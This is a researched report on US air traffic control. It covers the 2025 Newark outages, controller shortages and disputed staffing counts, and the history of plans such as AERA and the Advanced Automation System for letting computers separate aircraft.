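# Controller shortages, the 2025 Newark outages and the automation of US air traffic control

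## How air traffic control works, and what it would mean to give a machine authority

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding and keeps them moving in an orderly stream. In the United States it is run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also regulates aviation. The work depends on controllers who watch screens and talk on radios. By the mid-2020s the FAA was thousands of controllers short, and its equipment was in trouble too. In April and May 2025 the controllers who handle traffic for Newark Liberty International Airport, in New Jersey, twice lost their radar and radio for up to about 90 seconds. The government then set out to rebuild the whole system, and in September 2026 the FAA began to use an AI tool for planning traffic. The question is whether these crises moved decisions from people to machines or left the country more dependent on its controllers. Answering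 it requires knowing what controllers decide and what their software already does.

### One flight into Newark

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 313 FAA control facilities in *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025). They come in three main kinds, and an airliner flying from Chicago to Newark uses all three.

At the gate in Chicago, the pilots talk to the airport tower. Tower controllers work mainly by eye, from a glass-walled cab above the airfield. One directs aircraft on the ground as far as the runway, and another gives the clearance to take off. (A clearance is a controller's instruction or authorization, such as a heading, an altitude or permission to land.) Soon after takeoff, the tower passes the flight to a TRACON, a radar facility that handles aircraft climbing from and descending to airports in a region. The controllers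 there usually sit in a dark room and see aircraft only on radar. They give the pilots headings and altitudes until the flight leaves their airspace, when an en route center takes over. The FAA has 21 of these centers, which mostly handle aircraft cruising at high altitude. Each center divides its airspace into sectors with different controllers.

As the airliner descends toward New Jersey, it returns to the control of a TRACON. Until July 2024 this was N90, the New York TRACON in Westbury, Long Island. Since then it has been Area C of the Philadelphia TRACON. Pilots call it "Newark Approach", as NBAA (2024), the business aviation association, told its members before the change, and the same airspace includes Teterboro and three smaller airports. A controller in Philadelphia, about 80 miles from the runway, lines the airliner up for landing, and Newark's own tower then clears it to land.

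Pilots normally take instructions from one controller at a time. The FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control*, part of the rulebook its controllers must follow, requires a controller to eliminate any potential conflict with the other traffic they are responsible for before transferring an aircraft. The controller also normally tells the pilots whom to call next and on what frequency before they cross into the next controller's airspace.

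### From the radar to the screen

The controller in Philadelphia sees the airliner only as a symbol on a screen. That symbol is produced by a series of connected equipment, and any part can fail while the others keep working.

A primary radar locates aircraft by sending out pulses and timing the echoes. A beacon interrogator triggers a transponder aboard the aircraft, which replies with an identity code and an altitude. Most aircraft in controlled airspace also broadcast their satellite-derived position through ADS-B, which GAO described in *Air Traffic Control* (2024) as more precise than radar. A telecommunications line carries these reports to a computer, which matches them to one another and to the flight plan, and draws a moving symbol with a tag showing the flight's identity, altitude and speed. TRACONs use STARS (the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System) for this, and en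 route centers use ERAM (En Route Automation Modernization).

The last stretch, from computer to screen, is normally short but can be long. The FAA confirmed to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, that more than 400 facilities show radar pictures fed from elsewhere, though the outlet also heard that a TRACON's primary radar less commonly depends on such a feed. Newark's radar came to depend on one after the move to Philadelphia, because the processing stayed on Long Island.

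If a line fails, the radar picture freezes or disappears, even though the antenna is still turning. ERAM can keep an aircraft's symbol moving for a while along an estimated path, called a "coast track", but the FAA's *Section 13. Automation- En Route* forbids controllers to use coast tracks to separate aircraft.

Radio uses a separate chain of equipment. The controller's voice goes from a headset through a switch and along a line to a transmitter, which may be miles away, and the pilot's reply comes back through a receiver. A controller who loses radar but keeps the radio can still ask pilots where they are and assign them altitudes. With radar but no radio, the controller can see a problem develop but must find another way to reach the crew. Losing both is much worse, and it can happen because the two chains may depend on the same telecommunications. According to Flying's *Newark Airport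 Suffers Another 90-Second Radar Outage*, the FAA attributed the loss of both radar and radio in the second Newark blackout to a telecommunications outage.

Controllers have backups for the radio. GAO lists a backup network for aircraft en route and battery-powered emergency transceivers that work independently of a facility's communication system. It also lists a data link that lets controllers send non-urgent text messages to a cockpit display.

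### Separation and flow management

Separation means keeping aircraft at least a required distance apart. Flying's *Separation Standards* gives the usual minimums as 3 to 5 miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically, with the 3-mile minimum applying near airports. Controllers do this work seconds to minutes ahead. Two airliners flying head-on at 250 knots each, the usual speed limit below 10,000 feet, close about 5.6 nautical miles in 40 seconds.

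The conflict alert in a TRACON looks 40 seconds ahead. AVweb's *Inside Conflict Alert* explains the method. The software goes through every possible pair of tracked aircraft, discards those that pose no near-term problem, and checks the rest more closely. One test projects both aircraft forward in straight lines, another catches pairs that are already too close, and a third detects maneuvering aircraft so that the warning comes earlier. The en route version that AVweb describes looks 2.5 minutes ahead and lacks the maneuvering test.

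Straight-line projection produces false alarms near airports, where aircraft often point toward each other shortly before one of them turns. The FAA has tried to reduce these alarms. A shorter look-ahead time produces fewer of them but leaves less time to act on a real one. A field study suggested that 30 or 35 seconds might cut nuisance alerts without harming safety. The FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* described a later eight-week simulation in which working controllers handled traffic with different look-ahead times, without knowing which one was in use.

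En route controllers have a second tool, the conflict probe inside ERAM, which looks up to about 20 minutes ahead. It predicts each aircraft's path from flight plans, forecast winds, aircraft performance and tracking data. *Aircraft Conflict*, an FAA glossary entry reproduced by the flight-training company Angle of Attack, defines a red alert as a predicted gap of 5 nautical miles or less and a yellow alert as a gap of up to about 12. Controllers can also test a change before making it. If a pilot asks for a more direct route and the trial shows no alerts, the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools* advises controllers to make every effort to grant it, unless it would disrupt another sector.

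Traffic flow management is a separate job that matches the number of flights to available capacity, minutes to months ahead. The FAA's national Command Center and traffic management units at the en route centers are in charge of it, according to *Traffic Flow Management*, a guide from AOPA, the private pilots' association. If Newark can take fewer arrivals than the airlines have scheduled, these planners can give the Chicago flight a later departure time, so that it waits at the gate instead of in a holding pattern over New Jersey. The pilots hear of the delay from a controller in the Chicago tower. In a worse case, the Command Center orders a ground stop, which forbids aircraft bound for the overloaded airport from taking off, according to AVweb's *The Invisible Hand*.

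As aircraft get closer to arrival, Time Based Flow Management (TBFM) software calculates when each should cross a given point so that they reach the airport evenly spaced. Controllers then slow or turn aircraft to meet those times. SMART, the AI software of 2026, is also a planning tool.

A bad flow plan can waste fuel, strand passengers or send too many aircraft into one sector. It can also reduce safety by making a controller's job harder. But a controller still gives the aircraft their instructions, so letting a machine decide flow is a smaller step than letting it decide separation.

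### Four questions about authority

Decision authority is the power to have a choice take effect without another party's approval. Plenty of software influences controllers without having any. Four questions help to tell influence from authority:

1. Who proposes an action?
2. Whose approval makes it take effect?
3. What happens if nobody responds?
4. Who takes over when equipment fails?

Suppose two aircraft are descending toward Newark on converging courses, and STARS shows a conflict alert on a screen in Philadelphia. The alert marks the two aircraft but doesn't propose a solution, so the controller has to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. The FAA's *Section 14. Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)-Terminal* instructs controllers to evaluate an alert without delay and take appropriate action. They must also coordinate with any other controller involved,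 unless the situation calls for immediate action. Say the controller decides to turn one of the aircraft left.

A turn takes effect when the controller gives the instruction and the pilot follows it. The pilot also has some authority. A controller who judges two aircraft to be unsafely close must issue a safety alert and, if feasible, suggest a way out. Under the FAA guidance in Angle of Attack's *AIM Decoded*, the pilot alone then decides what to do.

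If nobody responds to the alert, the aircraft keep converging, and STARS sends nothing to the pilots. The controller can also suppress an alert, and the FAA treats that keystroke as a statement that the controller has acted or will act. As a last defense, airliners carry TCAS, a collision-avoidance unit that reads nearby transponders without help from the ground and displays a command to climb or descend. Even then, a pilot normally flies the maneuver.

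The alert uses the same tracks as the screen, so if the radar feed fails, the alert fails too and people take over. At en route centers, the FAA's procedure is to switch to alternate automation or to nonradar methods, in which controllers keep aircraft apart by altitude, time and the positions pilots report. Nonradar methods require much larger gaps between aircraft, so controllers can handle fewer flights.

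Controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft separated, and the FAA states in its rulebook that STARS "does not relieve the controller of the responsibility." The FAA still instructs controllers in the same rulebook to prefer automated procedures whenever workload, communications and equipment permit.

Unlike a conflict alert, a TBFM crossing time binds controllers by default. The software proposes the time, and once metering is under way, the FAA's *Chapter 11. Traffic Management Procedures* requires controllers to meet it within one minute either way. A controller who can't comply has to coordinate with a supervisor, traffic managers and neighboring sectors as appropriate. Separation still takes priority over the crossing time, and people decide when metering runs.

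Giving a machine authority over separation would change several things about how the conflict alert works, and the easiest to overlook is what happens when the controller does nothing. In advisory automation, software warns or recommends and leaves the decision to a person. It might work out a left turn and offer it to the controller with an "accept" button, and if the controller does nothing, the turn is not sent. The same software could instead send the turn straight to the cockpit unless the controller objects within ten seconds. The screen would look much the same and a person would still be supervising, but the software would now have authority, because it could turn an aircraft when the controller was too busy to respond. False alarms would also matter more. A controller can dismiss one easily, but software acting on one would turn an airliner for no reason, perhaps toward other traffic.

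The fourth question also gets harder, because if software let one controller handle twice as many aircraft, that controller would have to keep twice as many apart whenever the software stopped working.

### Two opposed expectations

On one view, a long enough shortage of controllers will lead to machines making more of the decisions, because the shortage makes automation more attractive. GAO found that the FAA had about 6 percent fewer controllers in 2025 than in 2015, while flights had grown by about 10 percent by 2024, and that hiring and training a new controller can take two to six years. Software that caught conflicts and issued routine clearances would let each controller handle more traffic, and the FAA could install it facility by facility without waiting for trainees to qualify.

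When a screen goes dark, safety depends on the controller's memory of where each aircraft was, the clearances already given, and the pilots. Such a failure makes people look indispensable, so it is hard to conclude from it that the room needs fewer controllers, or that computers relying on the same telephone lines should take over keeping aircraft apart.

Newark had both a controller shortage and failing equipment. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy compared the existing technology to an old flip phone and treated the failure as a reason to buy better machines. Paul Rinaldi, a former controller who was by then a vice president at the trade group Airlines for America, agreed with the comparison in an NPR interview that appears in Michigan Public's *How archaic tech, staff shortages and construction made a meltdown at Newark* (2025). Asked for the most critical upgrade, Rinaldi named more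 controllers first and then fiber-optic lines to replace copper. Neither would shift decisions from controllers to machines, and fiber would only bring controllers the same radar picture more reliably.

Staff shortages and equipment problems also make each other worse. Aerospace America describes a system so short of staff that minor equipment glitches can grow into major delays or even safety risks. Fallback procedures take more attention per aircraft, and controllers in an understaffed facility have little to spare.

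Another option is to reduce the number of flights, which requires no choice between people and machines. As Rinaldi said of Newark, the system slows down to stay safe. Flow managers can cut arrivals until the remaining controllers and working equipment can cope. Passengers face delays and cancellations, but authority over separation stays where it was.

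## 1981 to the 2010s: a strike, and the plans to let computers separate aircraft

In August 1981 the United States lost most of its air traffic controllers within a few days, a much sharper loss than the shortage of the 2020s. Their union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), had agreed in June to a contract that would have raised wages by as much as 11 percent. The members rejected it and voted to strike, as ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981* recounts. On August 3 President Ronald Reagan announced that he would fire anyone who did not return to work within 48 hours, but most of the strikers stayed out.

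About 12,300 of PATCO's 15,000 members struck, which at first grounded about 35 percent of the country's 14,200 daily commercial flights. The FAA dismissed about 11,400 controllers, 440 of whom eventually won their jobs back on appeal. These figures are the FAA's, as reported in the aviation magazine Airways.

About 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not struck and 900 military controllers (about 800 by the FAA's count) handled the remaining flights, according to *More Than a Labor Dispute*, a journal article on the strike. Together they numbered fewer than half of those who had walked out. Even so, traffic was back to 75 percent of normal within two days, according to ABA Journal.

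The FAA and the airlines had written detailed plans for a strike long before it came. The military helped by moving much of its flying to its own control facilities, Michael Ball of the Air Force told a working group for the *Review of the FAA 1982 National Airspace System Plan* (1982), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The FAA began hiring new applicants on August 17, according to UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike*, but controllers take years to train.

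The FAA never handed a controller's decisions to a computer during the emergency, and it had no computer that could have made them. In *Technology and the Future Evolution of the ATC System*, a chapter of an earlier assessment, OTA noted the National Transportation Safety Board's finding that computer outages dropped significantly after the strike, partly because traffic was lighter.

### AERA, a plan older than the strike

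In January 1982, five months after the firings, the FAA released its National Airspace System Plan, which set out how to rebuild air traffic control by 2000. The most radical part was Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA), in which computers would find conflicts, resolve them and eventually issue the clearances themselves.

AERA was conceived before the strike, though the strike may well have helped win support for it. *The AERA Concept* (Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis, 1981) set out the whole scheme for the FAA on March 24, more than four months before the walkout, and drew on several years of earlier work. The international controllers' federation, IFATCA, instead reads AERA as the government's answer to the strike. Its *Back To The Future* dates the last phase of AERA to the months after the firings and describes the purpose as replacing "pesky and disruptive controllers".

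The FAA expected flights under instrument rules to increase by 62 percent between 1978 and 1990. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis estimated that, without new tools, the controller workforce would have to grow by about 60 percent to keep up. They expected AERA to at least double the traffic each controller could handle, saving about $300 million a year in 1979 dollars, and to save the airlines another $250 million in fuel. They also hoped it would prevent errors. Controllers were mistakenly breaking the separation rules about 1.5 times a day, and more than half of the causes were lapses in coordination, attention, communication or judgment.

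The growth forecast was the weak part of this case. OTA pointed out that the FAA's traffic forecasts had usually been too high, and that a shortage of airport capacity would limit aviation more than control technology would. For example, getting aircraft to New York faster would help little if they had to wait there to land.

The fuel argument was better. Until shortly before 1981, controllers had kept flights from New York to Washington at 16,000 to 17,000 feet, although the airlines wanted 24,000 to 26,000. The lower altitude burned 7 to 8 percent more fuel, but it kept these flights below others that might be crossing, so controllers didn't have to coordinate each flight individually. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis wrote that on one restricted airway in the Northeast, an actual conflict would have arisen only about 1 percent of the time without the restriction. Controllers had no time to check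 each flight for conflicts, but a computer could check them all.

AERA would begin with an airline's flight plan. The computer would use the aircraft's type, its weight and the winds to predict where it would be at each moment, and compare that path with other aircraft's paths over the next 10 to 30 minutes. If two aircraft were going to pass too close, it would look for the smallest change that kept them apart. It would also share out any delay the destination airport required, and make sure slowing one aircraft did not put it in another's way. Then it would write a clearance, send it to the cockpit by data link or in a computer-generated voice, and wait for the acknowledgment. If the aircraft strayed from its clearance, the computer would work out a new one, and change other aircraft's clearances if necessary.

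The controller would be the "manager" of this process and could intervene at any point, but the computer's clearance would go out without needing anyone's approval, even if the controller had not looked at it. The computer would therefore have the authority to decide how to separate aircraft, which no conflict alert has ever had.

Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis also described a partly automated version that would do everything up to and including writing the clearance, and the controller would decide whether to send it. They saw this as a useful early product to put into service while the FAA replaced its computers.

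By the middle of the decade, the FAA planned to start using a first phase of AERA in 1993 and two more by 2000. Gary Nelson, who describes the last phase in *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* (2024), was an engineer at MITRE, the nonprofit research organization that developed AERA for the FAA, and took part in meetings with a team of working controllers. AERA 3 was a delicate subject because it would eliminate human sector controllers. Nelson believes the engineers had some success persuading the controllers that they would be better off supervising the automation than directing aircraft minute by minute.

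### When the computer stops

Controllers in 1981 had a manual procedure for computer failures. If the main computer at an en route center went down, a backup called DARC could still show radar returns, but it had no access to clearance data and could not label each aircraft with its call sign or intended route. *Technology and the Future Evolution of the ATC System* describes how controllers then tipped their screens from vertical to horizontal, marked each aircraft with a small plastic tag called a shrimp boat, and pushed the tags along by hand. This was slow, but the controllers knew roughly where each aircraft was going because they had been giving the pilots instructions a minute earlier.

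With AERA that would no longer be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller can keep 15 aircraft apart unaided and 30 with automation. This works while the software runs, but when it stops, the controller must separate all 30 unaided. Doubling the aircraft from 15 to 30 raises the number of pairs that could conflict from 105 to 435. The controller did not choose their routes, and may not have separated traffic by hand for months. Sending half of the aircraft elsewhere would bring the number back to 15, but the controller would have to give many instructions in the first few minutes, when they are least able to do so.

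So if automation allows more traffic than one controller can handle unaided, that controller can't take over when it fails. Nor can the facility call in a second controller for each sector, because the savings came from not employing one. AERA's planned doubling of productivity therefore depended largely on not employing the people who would be needed when it failed.

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), written by a panel the FAA had requested, argued that safety after a failure depends on how far the time available exceeds the time a controller needs to respond correctly. Heavier traffic shortens the time available because the next conflict comes sooner, while lack of practice and a poorer grasp of the situation lengthen the response. As an illustration, if the next conflict is two minutes away, a practiced controller who needs 30 seconds has 90 seconds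 to spare, but one who needs three minutes is a minute too late. The two effects add up, so a level of traffic that is safe in the first year of automation might not be safe in the tenth.

Robert Wesson and colleagues at the Rand Corporation had made much the same objection in November 1981, in a study that OTA reprinted in part. They doubted that a controller no longer involved in routine decisions would notice an error in time to correct it. They also thought the problem would get worse as the software improved, because its human managers would question it less often.

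Rand's alternative was "shared control". The FAA would introduce a series of tools that could each work without the others, and the controller would decide which tasks to give them. The machine would still take primary responsibility for routine separation at the lowest level. OTA observed that this plan would reach almost the same level of automation as AERA by a different route, perhaps with smaller gains in productivity. Rand wanted to keep controllers involved in the work every day and to let the FAA stop partway if a later tool was disappointing.

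Robert Simpson of MIT went further at one of OTA's working groups, and said that a human being should make every decision. "Otherwise, the machine is controlling, and the controller is trying to keep up", he warned.

The FAA disagreed. It expected the automated system to be more reliable than one in which people took an active part, and it argued that beyond a certain point it was unsound to back up a machine with a less reliable human. This is a serious argument, because naming people as the backup does nothing for safety if they can't cope with the traffic. But it leaves open what should back up the machine instead.

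### The designers' answer

Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis required that no failure of AERA should endanger an aircraft or leave a controller with a job they could not do. They accepted that the worst case, the loss of an entire en route center, would be too chaotic for controllers to sort out in time, as observers had said of earlier failures of major facilities. The first response to such a loss therefore had to be automatic.

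Their solution was to keep a backup clearance ready for every aircraft. During normal operation, AERA would continually calculate these clearances and store them outside the center, at radar and radio sites or at neighboring facilities. If the center failed, the clearances would go out automatically. Aircraft that could safely continue into the next center's airspace would do so. An aircraft that might run into a conflict would circle where it was, provided that its circle didn't overlap with another aircraft's. If that was impossible, it would fly to a given point and circle there. At the same time, the surrounding facilities would receive automatic orders to stop sending traffic.

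Controllers at another facility would then clear the circling aircraft out of the airspace one at a time, using old methods that need no radar. They would have time, because aircraft flying on instruments carry enough fuel to hold for 45 minutes. Early analysis suggested that about half of the traffic could continue into neighboring airspace, and that only 5 to 12 percent would have to fly far to find somewhere to hold.

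This meets the objection about the first few minutes, because the machine parks the aircraft before a controller takes over, so no one has to take over 30 moving aircraft. But as long as people are the fallback, the failed area can accept only as much traffic as they can manage. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis offered a more expensive version in which neighboring centers would keep a second set of AERA equipment running, with live copies of the flight data, and could take over the area at nearly full capacity. This would mean maintaining the software in two places and training people at the second site to run airspace they normally never handle.

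A computer that is running but wrong is harder to deal with than one that has stopped. If AERA misjudged where an aircraft was, its backup clearances might be wrong too, since they came from the same calculations. As an independent check, the designers suggested using several different algorithms for the same problem and comparing the answers. They also wanted to check AERA's tracks against those of ATARS, a separate ground system then under development that would watch for imminent collisions and send pilots avoiding maneuvers.

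The FAA dropped that check in the summer of 1981, when it chose TCAS, the collision-avoidance unit that airliners carry today, as its last safeguard against collisions. Ground stations would no longer send avoiding maneuvers to pilots. TCAS is a poor replacement for a failed control system because it acts only when two aircraft are already dangerously close and does not work out where they should go afterwards.

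A second layer can also give the pilot an instruction that conflicts with the controller's, so it is a safeguard only if everyone knows in advance which one to follow. On July 1, 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in Germany. Nelson writes that the apparent cause was a controller's instruction that overrode a command from TCAS.

Rand and the FAA argued mostly about things that nobody had measured. Rand conceded that there was no conclusive evidence on whether controllers could take over, although the available evidence suggested that they could not. Seventeen years later, the National Research Council panel was confident that unused skills fade, a nearly universal finding, but said that the size of the effect in air traffic control was not well known. It asked for studies of how controllers react to rare emergencies, and warned against planning around the median response time because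 the slowest response might matter more.

### The Advanced Automation System

AERA needed new computers, screens and software, which the Advanced Automation System was meant to provide. The FAA paid IBM and Hughes Aircraft to produce competing designs in 1984 and chose IBM in July 1988. The GAO report *FAA's Advanced Automation System* (1986) had put the cost at $3.2 billion. The FAA's estimate was $4.8 billion in 1988 and $5.9 billion in late 1993. By 1994 the agency thought the total might reach $7 billion, with important parts as much as eight years late.

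These later figures come from *Advance Automation System* (1998), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General that tried to establish where the money had gone. The contract had five parts. The table gives the auditors' estimates in millions of dollars.

| Part of the contract | What it was for | Spent | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peripheral Adapter Module Replacement Item | Connecting en route centers to radars and other outside systems | 95.3 | 0 |
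| Initial Sector Suite System | New screens, consoles and software for en route controllers | 806.1 | 469.0 |
| Terminal Advanced Automation System | The same for TRACONs | 396.6 | 375.7 |
| Tower Control Computer Complex | Automating airport towers | 95.5 | 91.2 |
| Area Control Computer Complex | New central computers for en route centers, and AERA | 28.6 | 28.6 |

Laboratories and other costs brought the contract to $1.5 billion, of which about $1 billion was wasted. For the whole program, including the design competition and support contracts, the FAA spent about $2.6 billion and lost about $1.5 billion. The Office of Inspector General acknowledged that these figures were rough, because the FAA had never fully accounted for what it salvaged and the auditors had to rely partly on officials' judgment.

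The part of the contract that was supposed to include AERA accounted for less than 2 percent of the spending. More than half went to the Initial Sector Suite System, which was meant to give en route controllers better equipment for their existing job. The program failed long before anyone could test whether a computer could be trusted to separate aircraft.

The project ran into trouble within about a year of the contract. IBM was to deliver the new consoles to the en route centers between January 1994 and October 1995, but the schedule slipped by 19 months in 1990 and by another 14 months in 1992. In April 1994 GAO told Congress that a further delay of 20 months was likely, which would put the consoles more than four years behind schedule.

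Software was the main difficulty. The FAA wanted key systems to work 99.99999 percent of the time, which allows about three seconds of failure a year. The software had to detect its own faults and recover without losing data, while carrying out hundreds of functions within seconds. IBM's design for this was so complicated that by 1994 the amount of code added, changed or deleted equaled the size of the whole program.

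Such a demand makes some sense for a system whose work people can't take over by hand, but it was far stricter than what AERA's designers had asked for. They had aimed for no more than one total failure of a center in 20 years, lasting at most an hour, or an average of at most three minutes a year. After the breakup, the FAA accepted up to five minutes of malfunctions a year in the systems that followed.

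The FAA also modified the contract more than 300 times in six years, and its officials told the Office of Inspector General that it had done so with little regard for cost or schedule. It struggled to settle matters such as the color of the monitors and the design of the electronic flight strips, which were to replace the paper slips on which controllers kept each flight's details. Over 80 percent of the spending was under terms that reimbursed IBM for its costs, so the government bore most of the risk. The agency also tried to do research, development and production at the same time.

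The auditors concluded that the plans had been too ambitious, that the FAA had supervised the software work badly, and that it had failed to settle its requirements. They found that federal purchasing rules were not to blame, and neither was a lack of money, since Congress had given the program most of what it asked for.

In June 1994 the FAA broke the program up. It canceled the TRACON consoles and the new central computers, and scaled the en route consoles back to a simpler product called the Display System Replacement, which reused about 40 percent of the software. TRACONs later got STARS under a separate contract with Raytheon. The FAA kept the tower equipment for a few more years, then decided it could not afford to install it widely.

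Nelson disputes the usual lesson, that the program was simply too big. Nelson worked on MITRE's cost-benefit analysis in the 1980s and thinks the gains to airlines from better routes would have outweighed even a realistic estimate of the cost. The analysts had expected much higher costs than the FAA did, and by Nelson's account the 1994 overrun came close to what they had predicted seven years earlier. Nelson blames Congress for canceling the system, though the FAA's administrator announced the restructuring. Nelson wrote the memoir 30 years later and no longer had the exact figures.

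The FAA had promised lower costs to the taxpayer, but in the same analysis Nelson's team found that the agency would at best break even on staff and maintenance, before counting the billions spent on building the system. The new equipment would cost more to maintain, because each controller would have more screens and processors. Merging facilities might reduce the number of controllers, but those who remained would earn more, because pay depended on how busy a facility was. Nearly all of the benefit went to the airlines and their passengers.

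### What was left of AERA

After the breakup, the FAA continued AERA's work on predicting conflicts, which led to the conflict probe that en route controllers use today. Nelson, who moved to the FAA and retired in 2011, knew of no other AERA function that had gone into service by then. AERA's designers had imagined a system that would handle every step from predicting a conflict to transmitting the clearance, but the probe sends nothing to pilots, and the FAA left the steps after prediction to people.

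Even the new screens took a long time to arrive. When Nelson retired, STARS was only about to replace the largest TRACONs' old computers, whose design dated from about 1973. The new en route system was arriving nearly two decades later than planned in the 1980s.

By then official advice had turned against AERA's final step too. Members of a House subcommittee had worried that automation would leave controllers unable to intervene, and their concern led to two National Research Council reports, *Flight to the Future* (1997) and its 1998 sequel. The council's panel wanted extensive automation in gathering and displaying information, and accepted letting software make decisions where little could go wrong. For risky and uncertain tasks, it recommended that software do no more than suggest actions, and it particularly wanted tools that would suggest ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft.

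The National Research Council panel assumed that a controller must always be able to intervene, and even take over completely. That premise limits traffic to the number of aircraft controllers could handle after a failure. The panel did not rule out designs that exceed this limit, but it asked that they prevent the loss of skill and attention, and that recovery from a failure not depend on abilities likely to fade. Backup clearances would meet the recovery requirement fairly well, because circling aircraft demand much less of a controller than aircraft continuing along their routes.

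Researchers in the United Kingdom have since returned to the idea of a machine that controls traffic by itself, using AI instead of hand-written rules. Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the country's main provider of air traffic control. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes the project's simulator, which reproduces the airspace of the London Area Control Centre. AI agents can practice giving instructions to simulated aircraft there, and qualified controllers can watch and assess them.

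The assessment draws on the course that NATS gives its trainees, according to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026). This is a sensible way to find out whether an agent can do a controller's ordinary work, and AERA never reached such a test. But it does not show whether people could take over and recover if the agent failed. To learn that, the researchers would have to switch the agent off in the middle of a busy session and hand the traffic to a controller who had only been watching.

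Project Bluebird also aims to run what it calls the world's first live shadow trial of a sector of airspace, and then trials with several agents in neighboring sectors. In a shadow trial, the software works on real traffic as it happens, but a human controller still gives the pilots their instructions.

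## The controller shortage up to 2025: causes, size and disputed counts

Human controllers still separate every aircraft, so the FAA has to employ enough of them to cover its busy days. By 2025 the agency, the controllers' union and outside reviewers all agreed that many facilities had too few, but they disagreed about the size of the shortage. The same workforce could be considered about 550 or nearly 4,000 controllers short, depending on how much of a controller's year the FAA set aside for work away from the screen and whether it counted trainees.

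### How many controllers a facility needs

The FAA's finance office has set staffing targets for decades. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) describes the office's method in detail. The office starts with the previous year's traffic and uses the time a skilled controller needs for each task to work out how many positions (jobs for one controller, such as directing aircraft on the ground) had to be open in every 15-minute period. It then fits those positions into eight-hour shifts with breaks and a meal. Finally, it takes the number of controllers needed on a day busier than about 90 percent of days in the year and adjusts it for forecast traffic.

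That is how many people must come to work on one busy day. But controllers also have days off, take leave, and spend time on training and meetings, so the office multiplies the number by an "availability factor" of 1.82. A facility that needs 50 controllers on a busy day would have a target of 91.

Two other calculations can raise the target. One limits controllers to an average of five hours on position per shift. It divides the facility's yearly hours on position by 1,040, which is five hours times the 208 shifts a year in which a typical controller handles traffic. The other sets a minimum crew for small facilities. The office uses the largest of the three results as the target. In 2024, the targets for all 313 facilities added up to 12,242 controllers.

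The rival target came from a working group of FAA staff and the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union. The FAA set up the group in 2012 to help decide which facilities should get new hires and transfers, and by 2016 the group was also producing targets. It asks each facility's manager and NATCA representative to mark which positions they need open in each half hour of a typical busy day. It checks their answers against past records and corrects those that are too far off. Then it divides the total hours by eight, multiplies by 1.3 to allow for breaks, and applies its own availability factor of 2.14. Under this method, the facility that needs 50 controllers on a busy day would have a target of 107. Nationally, the joint target was 14,633.

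Very little of this difference comes from asking the facilities what they need. Dividing each national target by its own availability factor gives about 6,730 controllers at work on a busy day under the finance method and about 6,840 under the joint method. The first figure is rough, because many facilities get their target from the five-hour calculation. The two sides therefore nearly agree on how many controllers the traffic requires, but disagree on how many the FAA must employ to have that many at work.

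A full-time controller has 2,087 paid hours a year. The finance office subtracts 357 for leave and 128 for other duties, which leaves 1,602. The working group subtracts 384 and 336, which leaves 1,367. Each factor is 2,087 divided by the hours left, then multiplied by 7/5 because traffic runs seven days a week and controllers work five.

Nearly 90 percent of the gap in hours comes from the other duties. Timekeeping records showed 200 hours of these duties a year, and the finance office assumes that controllers can do 72 of those hours during quiet periods. The working group supplemented the records with requirements from FAA orders, the union contract and training rules. For example, it allowed 95 hours for work with trainees and 75 for team meetings and performance reviews. It assumed that none of this work could be done during quiet periods.

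The finance method is flawed because its records omit some of the other duties and can't include training that a short-staffed facility skipped. An old shortage can therefore lower the target, because controllers who are too busy for training record fewer training hours, and the office may then conclude that they need less training time.

The joint method probably errs in the other direction. Controllers averaged only 3.79 hours on position per eight-hour shift in 2024, so at least some of them must have had time for other duties. The method also links the target to the number of trainees, so a temporary surge in hiring could make the FAA appear to need more controllers permanently. The National Academies committee tried to confirm the 336 hours and could not.

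Neither method is much use for estimating how many controllers automation might save. The finance office's task times date from 2008 for towers, 2009 for TRACONs and 2015 for en route centers, so they may not reflect newer software. The joint method uses a survey to capture current practice, but it can't predict the effect of a new tool.

### Who counts as a controller

Certified controllers can work every position at their facility. Controllers who were certified elsewhere and then transferred have to requalify, which typically takes a year and a half. Trainees have never been fully certified anywhere. The finance office counts certified and requalifying controllers toward its target, but NATCA counts only the certified ones.

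The FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* lists 10,693 certified controllers, 1,001 who were requalifying and 2,529 trainees as of September 20, 2025. The table compares these counts with the two targets for 2024.

| Who counts | Number | Against the finance target (12,242) | Against the joint target (14,633) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified controllers only | 10,693 | 1,549 short | 3,940 short |
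| Certified and requalifying | 11,694 | 548 short | 2,939 short |
| Everyone at a facility | 14,223 | 1,981 over | 410 short |

NATCA (2025) said the FAA was about 3,800 controllers short, based on a comparison of certified controllers with the joint target. The finance office's method gives a shortage of 548. The headcount is also uncertain, since GAO reported 13,164 controllers at facilities at the end of the same month, about 1,060 fewer than in the FAA's plan.

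The bottom row of the table overstates staffing, because a newly arrived trainee can't work any position alone. Leaving out all trainees would understate it, because they qualify on one position at a time and then work it without supervision. The National Academies committee recommended weighting people by how many hours they spend on position compared with a certified controller. In 2024, Austin's tower had a staff of 42, about 33 of them certified, which by this measure was equivalent to 37 certified controllers. The FAA said in its 2026 plan that it would adopt the measure.

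The working group counted only certified controllers because it wanted trainees to spend their time learning instead of filling gaps in the schedule. The committee found no apparent correlation between a facility's share of certified controllers and how fast it trained people.

### The National Academies study and the union's objection

Congress had asked for an independent comparison of the two methods, and the committee published it in June 2025. The committee preferred the finance method but wanted the FAA to adjust the results with a structured survey of facilities with unusual conditions. It argued that the shortage did not prove the finance model wrong, because between 2013 and 2023 the FAA had hired only about two-thirds of the controllers the model called for.

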